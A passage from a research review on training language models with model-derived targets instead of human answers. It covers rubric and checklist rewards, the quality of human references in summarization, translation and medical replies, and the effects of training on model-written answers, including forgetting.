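|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
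| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The "up to 30%" gain in the paper's summary is Llama's relative improvement, which equals nine points on a 100-point scale. Qwen, the strongest of the three at the start, gained only four points. On MATH-500, where the models trained on the test problems without seeing the answers, Llama rose from 0.42 to 0.56, Gemma from 0.70 to 0.78 and Qwen from 0.78 to 0.83.

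All three models did worse when they imitated merged answers than when they learned from checklists, and Llama ended up slightly below where it had started. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers merged the answers for imitation once, from the untrained model, whereas Compute as Teacher makes new pseudo-references as the policy improves.

GPT-4o also supplied the rewards during training, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what GPT-4o scores highly. The choice of judge affected results in a separate test with Llama as the policy. Training with a 70-billion-parameter judge led to a score of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, with a third model scoring both.

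Improvement stops once the rollouts agree. As the policy gets better, its eight answers become more alike, so merging them adds little to any one of them. When the researchers merged the trained policy's answers, the result was barely better than a single answer. If all eight also meet the same criteria, every advantage is zero. Improvement would also stop if the policy had settled on a mediocre answer.

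People still supplied the conversations, the instructions for merging and for writing criteria, and a penalty for answers longer than 750 tokens to discourage padding.

### Where the criteria come from

The simplest way to get a checklist is to show a model the question and have it write one. Jayalath and colleagues tried this with Llama, whose HealthBench score rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The score rose to 0.38 when the criteria came from a pseudo-reference, so more than half of that gain didn't depend on the pseudo-reference.

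Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) worried that a checklist written from the instruction alone would just repeat it, so the main method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also uses answers of varying quality. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each criterion a weight from 0 to 100.

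The researchers made checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat in this way. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt. The 72B model scored both answers 25 times on every criterion to average out noise, and a program also checked the criterion where possible. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

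The table gives results on five benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as word limits, and a program scores the responses. The other benchmarks rely mainly on judge models for scoring.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitating the 72B model's answers | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
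| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists from the instruction alone | 69.5 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Checklists from instruction and answers | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title is a little too strong. Training with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, produced better results than training with checklists on Arena-Hard and much better results on AlpacaEval. But Skywork made the policy worse at following precise instructions, and only the full checklist method caused no declines. The full checklist method's gain on IFEval was just 0.1 points under strict scoring and 2.3 points under more lenient scoring.

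The rows that involve the 72B model are more informative. The same model supplied answers to imitate, overall scores, or scores on a checklist, and only the checklists clearly helped. Without a checklist, the judge sometimes missed obvious faults. It gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

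Showing the checklist writer some answers helped on two of the three benchmarks tested and made no real difference on InFoBench. The reason for the gains is less clear. When the researchers manually checked 50 prompts, they found these checklists more comprehensive than those written from the instruction alone (82.0 against 74.0). GPT-4o compared the checklists for all 500 prompts in the set and rated them less comprehensive (64.8 against 69.2), but still preferred them overall.

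The human input included the WildChat users' prompts and one criterion that the researchers wrote by hand. In early experiments, the policy sometimes gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. This requirement had the full weight of 100.

A model can base its criteria on reference answers where a dataset already has them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. Several frontier models use the question and any available reference to propose criteria, which are then merged. A program checks exact values, such as a time or a number, and a judge handles the rest.

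Minor strengths cannot make up for serious faults, because an answer that fails a criterion marked essential gets a reward of zero. On three different training sets, this method gave an average score across 15 benchmarks that was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that rewarded only the final answer. The human contribution is whatever people put into the datasets' reference answers.

### Criteria from a contrast

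A checklist is of little use if every rollout passes it or every rollout fails. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model compare a strong teacher's answer with a weaker one from the policy and turn the differences into criteria. For example, if only the teacher's answer tells a patient to measure their blood pressure at home, that advice becomes a criterion. Anything both answers contain can also become a criterion, since it is probably essential.

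They also rewrite the questions, because a very open question has too many good answers for any checklist to cover. One user asked roughly what testosterone level is safe for men. Without help, a model narrowed this to a question about the exact upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six of the resulting criteria, so they would have provided no training signal.

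In QUBRIC, four teacher models first answer the original question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers. The new question describes a situation where one or two of those points form the core of the answer. The question about testosterone became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter's high reading. Ten of its 13 criteria separated better answers from worse ones.

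This makes grading easier but changes what the model practices, because the user wanted to know what was safe, while the new question would suit a medical exam.

A good criterion in QUBRIC contains the knowledge the judge needs. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is easy to check, while "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to work out what is accurate. In a test, five judges agreed more on self-contained criteria than on vaguer ones (chance-corrected agreement of 0.72, against 0.61), although only 59 of the 5,386 judgments involved the vaguer kind.

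The researchers kept only the 8,000 questions on which the untrained policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these, with 30% of the reward coming from general criteria for safety, factual accuracy and formatting. Its score rose from 71.0 to 76.5 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 51.6 to 58.9 on creative writing, but its IFEval score fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

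Both parts of the method seem to matter. When the criteria came from the teacher's answer alone, the score on difficult prompts was 71.1, no better than before training. With contrasting answers but the users' original questions, the score was 68.6.

The size of the gain depends on which model does the scoring. After Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, one of the evaluation judges, the researchers ran further tests with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. In those tests, the improvement on difficult prompts was 2.6 points instead of 5.5.

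The original questions came from users' shared chatbot conversations. As a check, human annotators labeled 100 of the judges' decisions. The judge that supplied the training rewards agreed with the annotators on 83, and in 16 of its 17 errors it gave credit that they would have withheld. The true agreement may be lower, since the annotators could see the judges' verdicts before deciding.

### Checklists for the teacher

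All these methods reduce a checklist to one number for the whole answer, so a score of 0.8 doesn't show which sentence lost the other 0.2. Gu and colleagues try to keep that information with rubric-conditioned self-distillation, in which the same model is both student and teacher.

In the first of the method's two stages, the student receives a question and writes a checklist for it. The teacher receives the question and a reference answer, and computes its own probabilities for each next token of the student's checklist. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns to write the kind of checklist that somebody who had read the reference answer would write, without ever copying the answer itself.

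In the second stage, the student answers the question, and the teacher sees the question and a checklist $r$ from the first stage. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

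Suppose the student has begun its reply to the patient with "You". It gives a probability of 0.6 to "have", which would lead to a diagnosis, and 0.4 to "may". The teacher's checklist includes the criterion about avoiding a definitive diagnosis, so the teacher gives 0.1 to "have" and 0.9 to "may". The divergence at this position is $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.4)$, or about 0.55. Training reduces it by making "may" more likely at this position. Where student and teacher already agree, the divergence is close to zero and training changes little.

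A teacher with a reference answer could give the same word-by-word guidance, but would tend to steer the student toward one solution. Gu and colleagues observed that students trained that way often recalculated results they already had. A checklist should allow more than one way to reach the answer.

On Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average score across six benchmarks, mostly in science, from 65.9 to 70.6. Self-distillation from reference answers reached 69.7, reinforcement learning with checklist rewards reached 69.6, and reinforcement learning with a judge's overall score reached 69.2. GPT-4.1 mini judged the open-ended answers. The reference answers for the first stage still come from people or whoever wrote the original datasets.

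A further experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When the teacher received a checklist from a different question, the average was still 70.0, and one generic checklist for all questions gave 69.9. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore didn't require the right criteria. The researchers suggest that the teacher probably uses the reference answer to correct a bad checklist, but according to their formula, the second-stage teacher doesn't have the reference answer. Most of the benefit may also come from the word-by-word guidance, with almost any list of criteria being enough to make the teacher slightly more careful than the student.

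## How good were the human-written answers?

Developers who replace human answers with model-derived targets often argue that the human answers were never very good, and for several widely used datasets they are right. But some of the worst "gold" answers came from people who weren't answering the question, and careful professionals still beat the best models in some recent tests. How good the human answers seem also depends heavily on who scores them.

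### Summaries that nobody wrote as summaries

Researchers who wanted hundreds of thousands of news summaries couldn't pay people to write them, so they took text from news sites. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the bullet points that editors attached to articles. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest. Journalists write that sentence to be read with the article, so it may be the only place they give a person's full name. A model that learns from XSum therefore has to produce details missing from the text it receives.

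In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators compare 500 of XSum's reference summaries with the articles. The annotators found unsupported information in about 77% of the summaries, though most of these were probably good opening sentences for their articles.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues separated the quality of the datasets from the quality of human writing in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023). Human annotators rated the datasets' reference summaries below those by a good GPT-3 model. The researchers then hired freelance writers to summarize some of the articles, and annotators rated the freelancers' summaries about as good as the model's. Because people judged both comparisons, an automated scorer's bias toward model prose can't explain the result. Comparing the model only with the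 datasets' references would have wrongly suggested that it summarized news better than people do.

### "Gold or Gilded?"

In January 2024, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues asked in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* whether human reference translations were really a gold standard ("Gold or Gilded?"). They used professionally translated sentences from FLORES-200, with 2,009 sentences per direction, pairing English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and a much smaller translation model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, translated the same sentences. Two automatic scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated every translation against the source text alone. The table shows how often each scorer rated the model's translation above the human reference.

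| Direction | Model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Into English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 73% | 60% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |
| Out of English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 42% | 35% |

The models did much better when translating into English, mainly because of how FLORES-200 was built rather than because of bad translators. The dataset started with English sentences, which people translated into the other languages. When a model translates into English, the reference is therefore the original sentence, and the model's input is a human translation of it. A model that follows that translation closely will tend to look more faithful to it than the original does.

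Xu and colleagues give an example of a flawed English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP stands for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. They fault it for leaving out the council's full name, and prefer GPT-4's version, in which Martelly has been selected for the council for the fifth time. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the English sentence means that this was the fifth council of his presidency. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it and introduced an error into the Chinese text, which GPT-4 then translated accurately.

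The figures for translation out of English are better evidence because those references are human translations. The references averaged slightly higher than GPT-4's output on both scorers (87.9 against 87.3 on KIWI-XXL, and 94.4 against 94.2 on XCOMET). GPT-4's output still scored higher on a large minority of sentences, and on nearly half under KIWI-XXL.

Those wins are only as reliable as the scorers' judgment of single sentences. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested smaller versions of the same two scorers on translations that people had already judged. The scorers were in effect choosing the better of two translations, and they agreed with the human judges 57% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The translations came from 2025 systems, many of them close in quality, so the larger scorers probably had an easier task in 2024.

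The same team also used two automatic scorers to choose among as many as 26 machine translations of each document. About 145 of the 3,277 chosen translations were in the wrong language. Many were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh or Belarusian.

Another automatic measure from 2024 also often rejected human translations. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) used a program that matches words in the source with words in the translation, and preferred whichever translation covered most of the source, which was usually ChatGPT's. Such a measure can catch real omissions, but it can also give a low score to a translation that replaces an idiom with a natural phrase, because several words are left without a match.

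### When people do the judging

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge human translations alongside those of dozens of systems. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed its campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators marked every error with its type and severity. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error.

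The second finding is less damning than it sounds. The 2022 English–Chinese references had errors in 86% of segments but still ranked first of 13. That release combined three rounds of annotation, so it includes more marked errors than a single reader would have found.

The claim in *REBEAL*'s subtitle that human references are "no longer the best translation" was too sweeping even a year later. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers texts that the organizers had mostly selected for difficulty. Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For 13 of those 15 pairs, professional annotators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro except in Egyptian Arabic, where it was GPT-4.1, and Chinese, where it was the specialized system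 Algharb.

| Language pair | Human | Best model | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
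| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

In the other two pairs, annotators counted errors by severity. The human translation ranked first on its own for Japanese to Chinese and shared first place with two models for English to Korean.

Some of this variation comes from the models, which have seen far less Icelandic than Russian, and some must come from the translators. A different sponsor paid for each language pair, so several agencies did the work, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that nobody edited it to the standard of a sworn or published translation. The Russian reference scored badly with both automatic judges and people, which suggests it was a weak translation. An agency's ordinary work was sometimes much better than the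 best 2025 model's and sometimes much worse. A high rank also doesn't guarantee a good translation, since the human translation into Maasai came second with only 9.6 points out of 100.

The human judges made mistakes too. A researcher with translation experience examined the Serbian annotations and found that the judges had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents and concluded that the official results might have underrated the human translation, but that Gemini's was still clearly better.

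In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a second group of professional translators judged ten of the Japanese translations on 97 segments from the same test. The human version, first in the official ranking, now came between third and fifth, depending on how many translations an annotator saw at once. Annotators agreed most when they saw three at once, and in that setting Gemini scored 83.2 and the human translator 81.3. Even then, two annotators who scored the same translation differed by an average of 17 points. The 97 segments covered news, social media and video but no fiction, which may explain some of the change in ranking.

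*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise reports that people agree much less when they mark detailed errors or work in languages with little data. Averaging over many segments removes much of this noise, but a lead of two or three points in the table is still weak evidence of a real difference. The ten-point lead in Icelandic is harder to explain as noise.

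In 2026, a human entry, translated from scratch, again ranked first among 44 entries, whether scores were averaged over segments or over whole documents. Kanojia and colleagues, whose own system took part, recalculated the results from the released annotations. A second human entry, in which people edited machine translations, ranked eighth by segment and second by document. It had fewer marked errors than the translations from scratch (0.81 per segment against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The ranks are approximate because human entries were available in only six of the 16 language pairs and not every entry was judged on the same texts.

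### When a model does the judging

A model judge ranked the same two kinds of human translation far apart. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that scored the entries without a reference answer. The edited machine translations got an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while the translations from scratch averaged 13.3.

The paper offers two explanations for the judge's preference for edited translations. The judge may have correctly scored edited text as more polished than a first draft, or it may have been too lenient toward translations that stay close to the source's structure, as edited machine output tends to. The paper deferred to the human evaluation, which ranked the translations from scratch first. That favors the second explanation, although the two rankings cover different sets of language pairs. A developer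 who trusted this judge would have concluded that editing a model's draft produces superb reference answers and writing without one produces mediocre ones.

The scorers in "Gold or Gilded?" also rated translations without a reference, so they may have the same bias toward translations that stay close to the source. Model judges are also known to favor model-written text in general.

Kanojia's team found that a weaker translation can still be a good reference. Human judges gave the team's pseudo-references, which automatic scorers had selected from machine translations, a score of 78.0, compared with 83.7 for from-scratch human translations of the same segments. The team then ranked 30 systems by how closely their wording overlapped with each set. Both rankings matched the human judges' order about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human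 translations. GPT-5.5 was a suspicious exception, because it had produced 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest overlap with them, but came only eighth with human judges.

The pseudo-references did as well as the human translations on software text but scored 14 points lower on speech. Most of their weakness came from documents where the scorers selected a smaller open model's translation over a leading model's. Better selection might therefore have closed much of the gap.

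### Better on average, worse at something

A single score can also hide what people do well. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translation systems had become more accurate than the human reference, but the human translation was still clearly more fluent. Which is better depends on the text. Accuracy matters most in instructions for a medicine, but a reader of a novel might accept a slightly less accurate sentence if it sounds more natural.

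To give credit for good writing, the researcher who reexamined the Serbian translations marked passages that were unusually idiomatic and kept the full meaning. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's, and 1% or less in most of the others. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors, had the highest share at 5.7%. So machine translations can be idiomatic too, and a judge who only counts errors will miss this quality in both human and machine translations.

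At Amazon's translation service, people corrected the output of older systems, and newer models may now translate better than the corrected text. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such corrections are worse than a new model's output on most dimensions but still better on a few, such as following a style guide. Because the editors worked from the older systems' drafts, part of what looks like poor human work is vocabulary and sentence structure carried over from those drafts.

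### Physicians with and without drafts

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it tested whether model drafts helped physicians write better replies. It asked physicians to write the best reply they could to conversations from HealthBench. One group worked without AI. A second group could start from replies by OpenAI's models from late summer 2024 and change them however they liked, and a third could do the same with replies by its models from April 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the results against HealthBench's physician-written checklists.

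Physicians who wrote alone scored well below both generations of models. Those who started from the older models' replies improved on them. Well under a year later, the models had improved so much that physicians who started from the newer replies scored about the same as the drafts.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an expert's answer is the best one available. Doctors wrote these answers, and other doctors decided what a good reply should contain. But doctors rarely write full chatbot replies, and a reply scores higher on a checklist when it covers more points. Suppose ten equally weighted criteria apply to the patient with high blood pressure. A doctor writes four correct sentences about salt, exercise, a follow-up appointment and the symptoms that need urgent care. If each sentence meets one criterion, the reply gets 0.4. A model that writes 500 words and meets eight criteria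 gets 0.8, even if the patient stops reading after the first paragraph.

HealthBench subtracts points for harmful or unhelpful content, which limits how much an answer can gain from padding. But it gives a physician no credit for picking out the few things a patient most needs to hear, unless someone wrote a criterion for that.

Length is a weaker objection to the results where physicians started from drafts, because the drafts already covered a lot. But the checklist can still miss improvements. A physician who corrects a subtle mistake gains nothing if no criterion mentions it, and one who cuts a tedious paragraph may lose points. The physicians may have improved the April 2025 replies in ways the score didn't measure, or they may have had little to add. A blind comparison by other physicians or by patients would help tell which.

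### Human answers that models wrote

Some annotators now secretly use a model to write "human-written" answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten summaries of medical research. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries.

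In a larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, about 30% of participants used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it. The share fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use one and made it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. In a survey that Zhang, Xu and Alvero published in 2025, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. Because this figure is self-reported, the true share may be higher.

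These people earn little for each task and have reason to hurry. Physicians and professional translators may behave differently, but this is difficult to check. Kanojia's team verified that no human translation in the 2026 test was identical to one of its pseudo-references for a whole document. The edited machine translations also passed that check, so it can't show that an agency's translator didn't start from a machine translation.

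Undisclosed use of models distorts any comparison between human and model answers. If a chatbot wrote a third of the "human" answers, the comparison will understate the difference between the two sides, whichever is better. A developer who buys such an answer also pays a contractor's price for a model-derived target, without knowing which model wrote it.

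## Does training on model-written answers give better models?

A highly rated answer can still be a poor one to learn from. Researchers can test this by training models on the same prompts with answers from different sources, then comparing the resulting models. In the most direct tests of this kind, small models learned mathematics much better from model-written solutions than from human ones. The evidence on open-ended questions is less direct, because many of those experiments compare ways of using a model's answers and include no human-written ones.

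### The same problems with different authors

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the questions in five datasets that already had human-written solutions. They then fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on each set of answers, using at most 1,000 examples per dataset. All scoring was automatic, either by comparing final answers or by running code.

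The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral solved 41.3% of the test problems before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions, 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions and 58.6% after training on Claude's. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on three of the datasets after training on different answers. ECQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with human explanations of the right choice.

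| Answers used to train Mistral-7B | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Human | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4, with longer step-by-step explanations | 57.4 | 23.9 | 71.0 |
| Human, expanded by GPT-4 in the human style | 50.6 | 22.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4, in a less predictable paraphrase | 54.7 | 23.1 | 70.2 |
| Mistral's attempts, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |
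| Human, rewritten by Mistral | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |

On mathematics, training on the human solutions hardly helped, so they were a weak baseline for GPT-4's solutions. On ECQA, training on the human explanations helped a great deal, and training on GPT-4's explanations scored only about four points higher. GPT-4's explanations also relied on some human input, because the researchers gave it the correct choice and asked only for the explanation.

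### Why model-written text may be easier to learn

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call familiarity. Before training, both small models had much lower perplexity on model-written answers than on human-written ones, even when a different model had written the answers. This may be because the small models and the models that wrote the answers were pretrained on much of the same text. Training on such answers has to change less of the model's style.

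A more obvious explanation is that GPT-4 writes out more steps, but even longer explanations didn't help. One human solution in the algebra set fits two alternative methods into a few lines, while GPT-4's solution to the same problem states the theorem and works through the calculation. GPT-4's step-by-step solutions to the GSM8K problems were longer still, averaging 283 tokens against 180 for its ordinary ones. Training on them produced a slightly worse model, and training on its step-by-step algebra solutions produced a much worse one.

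To vary predictability alone, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity. Training on the less predictable versions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score from 60.0% to 54.7%, still 11 points above its score after training on human solutions. Unless the human solutions were far less predictable than these paraphrases, something else about GPT-4's answers must have helped too.

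GPT-4 may be better at solving and explaining these problems than the people who wrote the solutions. In the best test of this, which did not use GPT-4, the researchers had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style and discarded the rewrites with a wrong final answer. Training on the remaining 74% raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 51.0%. This achieved nearly half of the improvement that GPT-4's solutions gave over human ones.

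Discarding the failed rewrites also changed which problems Mistral learned from. On algebra, where only 24% of the rewrites passed, the researchers controlled for this by training on the human solutions to the same 240 problems. Mistral scored 17.4% with those and 19.6% with its own rewrites, a difference of about 17 test problems. So familiarity probably matters, but judging by this experiment, much less than the 16-point gap between GPT-4's and human solutions might suggest.

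Training on human answers gave a better model in one of the tests. When Mistral was trained on its own correct answers to ECQA questions, it scored 58.6%, more than nine points below the model trained on human explanations. The researchers read the training data and found that Mistral had often picked the right option without sound reasoning.

The Llama 2 results support training on model-written answers less strongly. Llama 2 scored 42.8% on GSM8K after training on GPT-4's solutions and 36.4% after training on human ones, but on one set of programming problems its scores were nearly the same with human (20.0%), GPT-4 (20.2%) and Claude (20.4%) solutions. Human solutions sometimes carried over better to other tasks. After training on human algebra solutions, Llama 2 solved 36.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 35.0% after training on GPT-4's and 31.7% after training on Claude's. Llama 2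 also couldn't follow the instructions for rewriting human solutions, so the best test of familiarity covers only Mistral.

### Forgetting

Whether a human or GPT-4 wrote the answers had a larger effect on what the models forgot. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% when it trained instead on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. Llama 2's GSM8K score fell from 35.0% to 13.2% after training on human explanations for ECQA, but rose to 37.9% when it trained instead on GPT-4's.

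Several papers from 2026 start from a similar idea. *MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as

$$\mathcal{F}(D) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_D) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the model before training, $\theta_D$ is the model after training on dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average negative log-probability of text that the original model would produce. If the trained model finds its old output less likely, $\mathcal{F}$ is positive. The paper's hypothesis is that unlikely tokens in the training answers do most of the damage, since the model can learn likely ones with very little change to its parameters. *RAFT* (2026) likewise blames unfamiliar style and has the model rewrite the answers first.

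Unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, though. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes experiments in which a model was trained on invented facts. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced what the model already knew by about 10 percentage points. Self-distillation made this loss substantially smaller. A general penalty on changing the model's parameters did so only when it was so strong that the model also failed to learn the new facts.

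Models also forgot less when the new facts were about random character strings instead of meaningful names. Random strings are hardly more familiar to a model than names are, so the forgetting seems to come largely from new facts interfering with related old ones.

Self-distillation can also protect a model by preventing it from learning much. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a self-distillation method that Shenfeld and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. In this method, the student writes the answer, and the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the reference answer.

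Zhu and colleagues also tested their own method, gold-conditioned distillation. At each point in the reference answer, the student learns to match the next-word probabilities of the copy that has read that answer, so the student never has to write anything during training. Suppose the reference answer for the patient with high blood pressure says "reduce salt". Ordinary fine-tuning treats "cut" and "banana" as equally wrong substitutes for "reduce". The copy might give "reduce" a probability of 0.8 and "cut" 0.15, and the student learns to match both.

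The first four numeric columns show average accuracy on four new tasks, one on tool use and three on science. The last four show average scores on five general benchmarks, before and after the model learned the tool-use task.

| Model | New tasks: before | Ordinary | Student writes | Gold-conditioned | General: before | Ordinary | Student writes | Gold-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
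| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6 | 68.9 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 61.2 |

When the student wrote its own answers, three of the four models forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning, but all four learned less on average. Llama kept its general score but became worse at the new tasks than before training. With gold-conditioned distillation, every model learned slightly more than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot about as much or slightly less.

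This experiment compares ways of using the same reference answers, not human-written answers with model-written ones. The results suggest that developers can keep the content of a reference answer while avoiding some of the harm from its unfamiliar wording, although the benefit was less than two points on the new tasks and less than one on the old ones.

### Replacing the weakest human answers

Developers can mix human-written and model-written answers in one dataset. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) start with unreliable human answers and, in each round, replace only those that an annotator considers worse than a model's.

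1. The researchers split the dataset in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it hasn't seen. On the prompts it trained on, it would be likely to repeat the mistakes in the answers.
3. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. The new answer replaces the old one if the annotator prefers it. The researchers cap the number of replacements per round and give priority to the choices the annotator was most confident about.
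5. They train a fresh copy of the base model on the updated dataset.

Ye and colleagues compared iterative label refinement with direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that leaves the dataset unchanged. In four simulations covering mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, a small model stood in for an unreliable human and supplied both the answers and the comparisons. Label refinement did better in all four, while preference training brought little or no improvement.

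Preference training seems to have failed because the model had to avoid learning from mistaken comparisons while also unlearning errors from the original answers. A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point helps with the first but prevents the large changes needed for the second. Label refinement avoids this conflict by starting again from the base model each time.

The annotator's choices were essential. When the researchers replaced the same share of answers without asking the annotator for a comparison, the models got worse with each round. So using model-written answers isn't enough, even if the model is more accurate on average than the data it learned from.

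In one study, human workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with only one to two minutes for each. One worker, asked to explain what a random forest is, described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. A model trained on such answers correctly explained that a random forest is a machine-learning method built from many decision trees, and another worker chose the model's answer. In each of the two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time.

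Label refinement again improved the final model, Llama 3 70B, more than preference training did. GPT-4o did the scoring and may have favored the model's longer answers over the workers' short ones. The researchers also replaced at most 10% of the answers per round, so at least 800 of the 1,000 answers in the final dataset were still written by people. The study supports replacing the worst rushed answers but provides little evidence about replacing careful ones. In the simulations, preference training worked well when both the answers and the comparisons were reliable.

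### References from a stronger model

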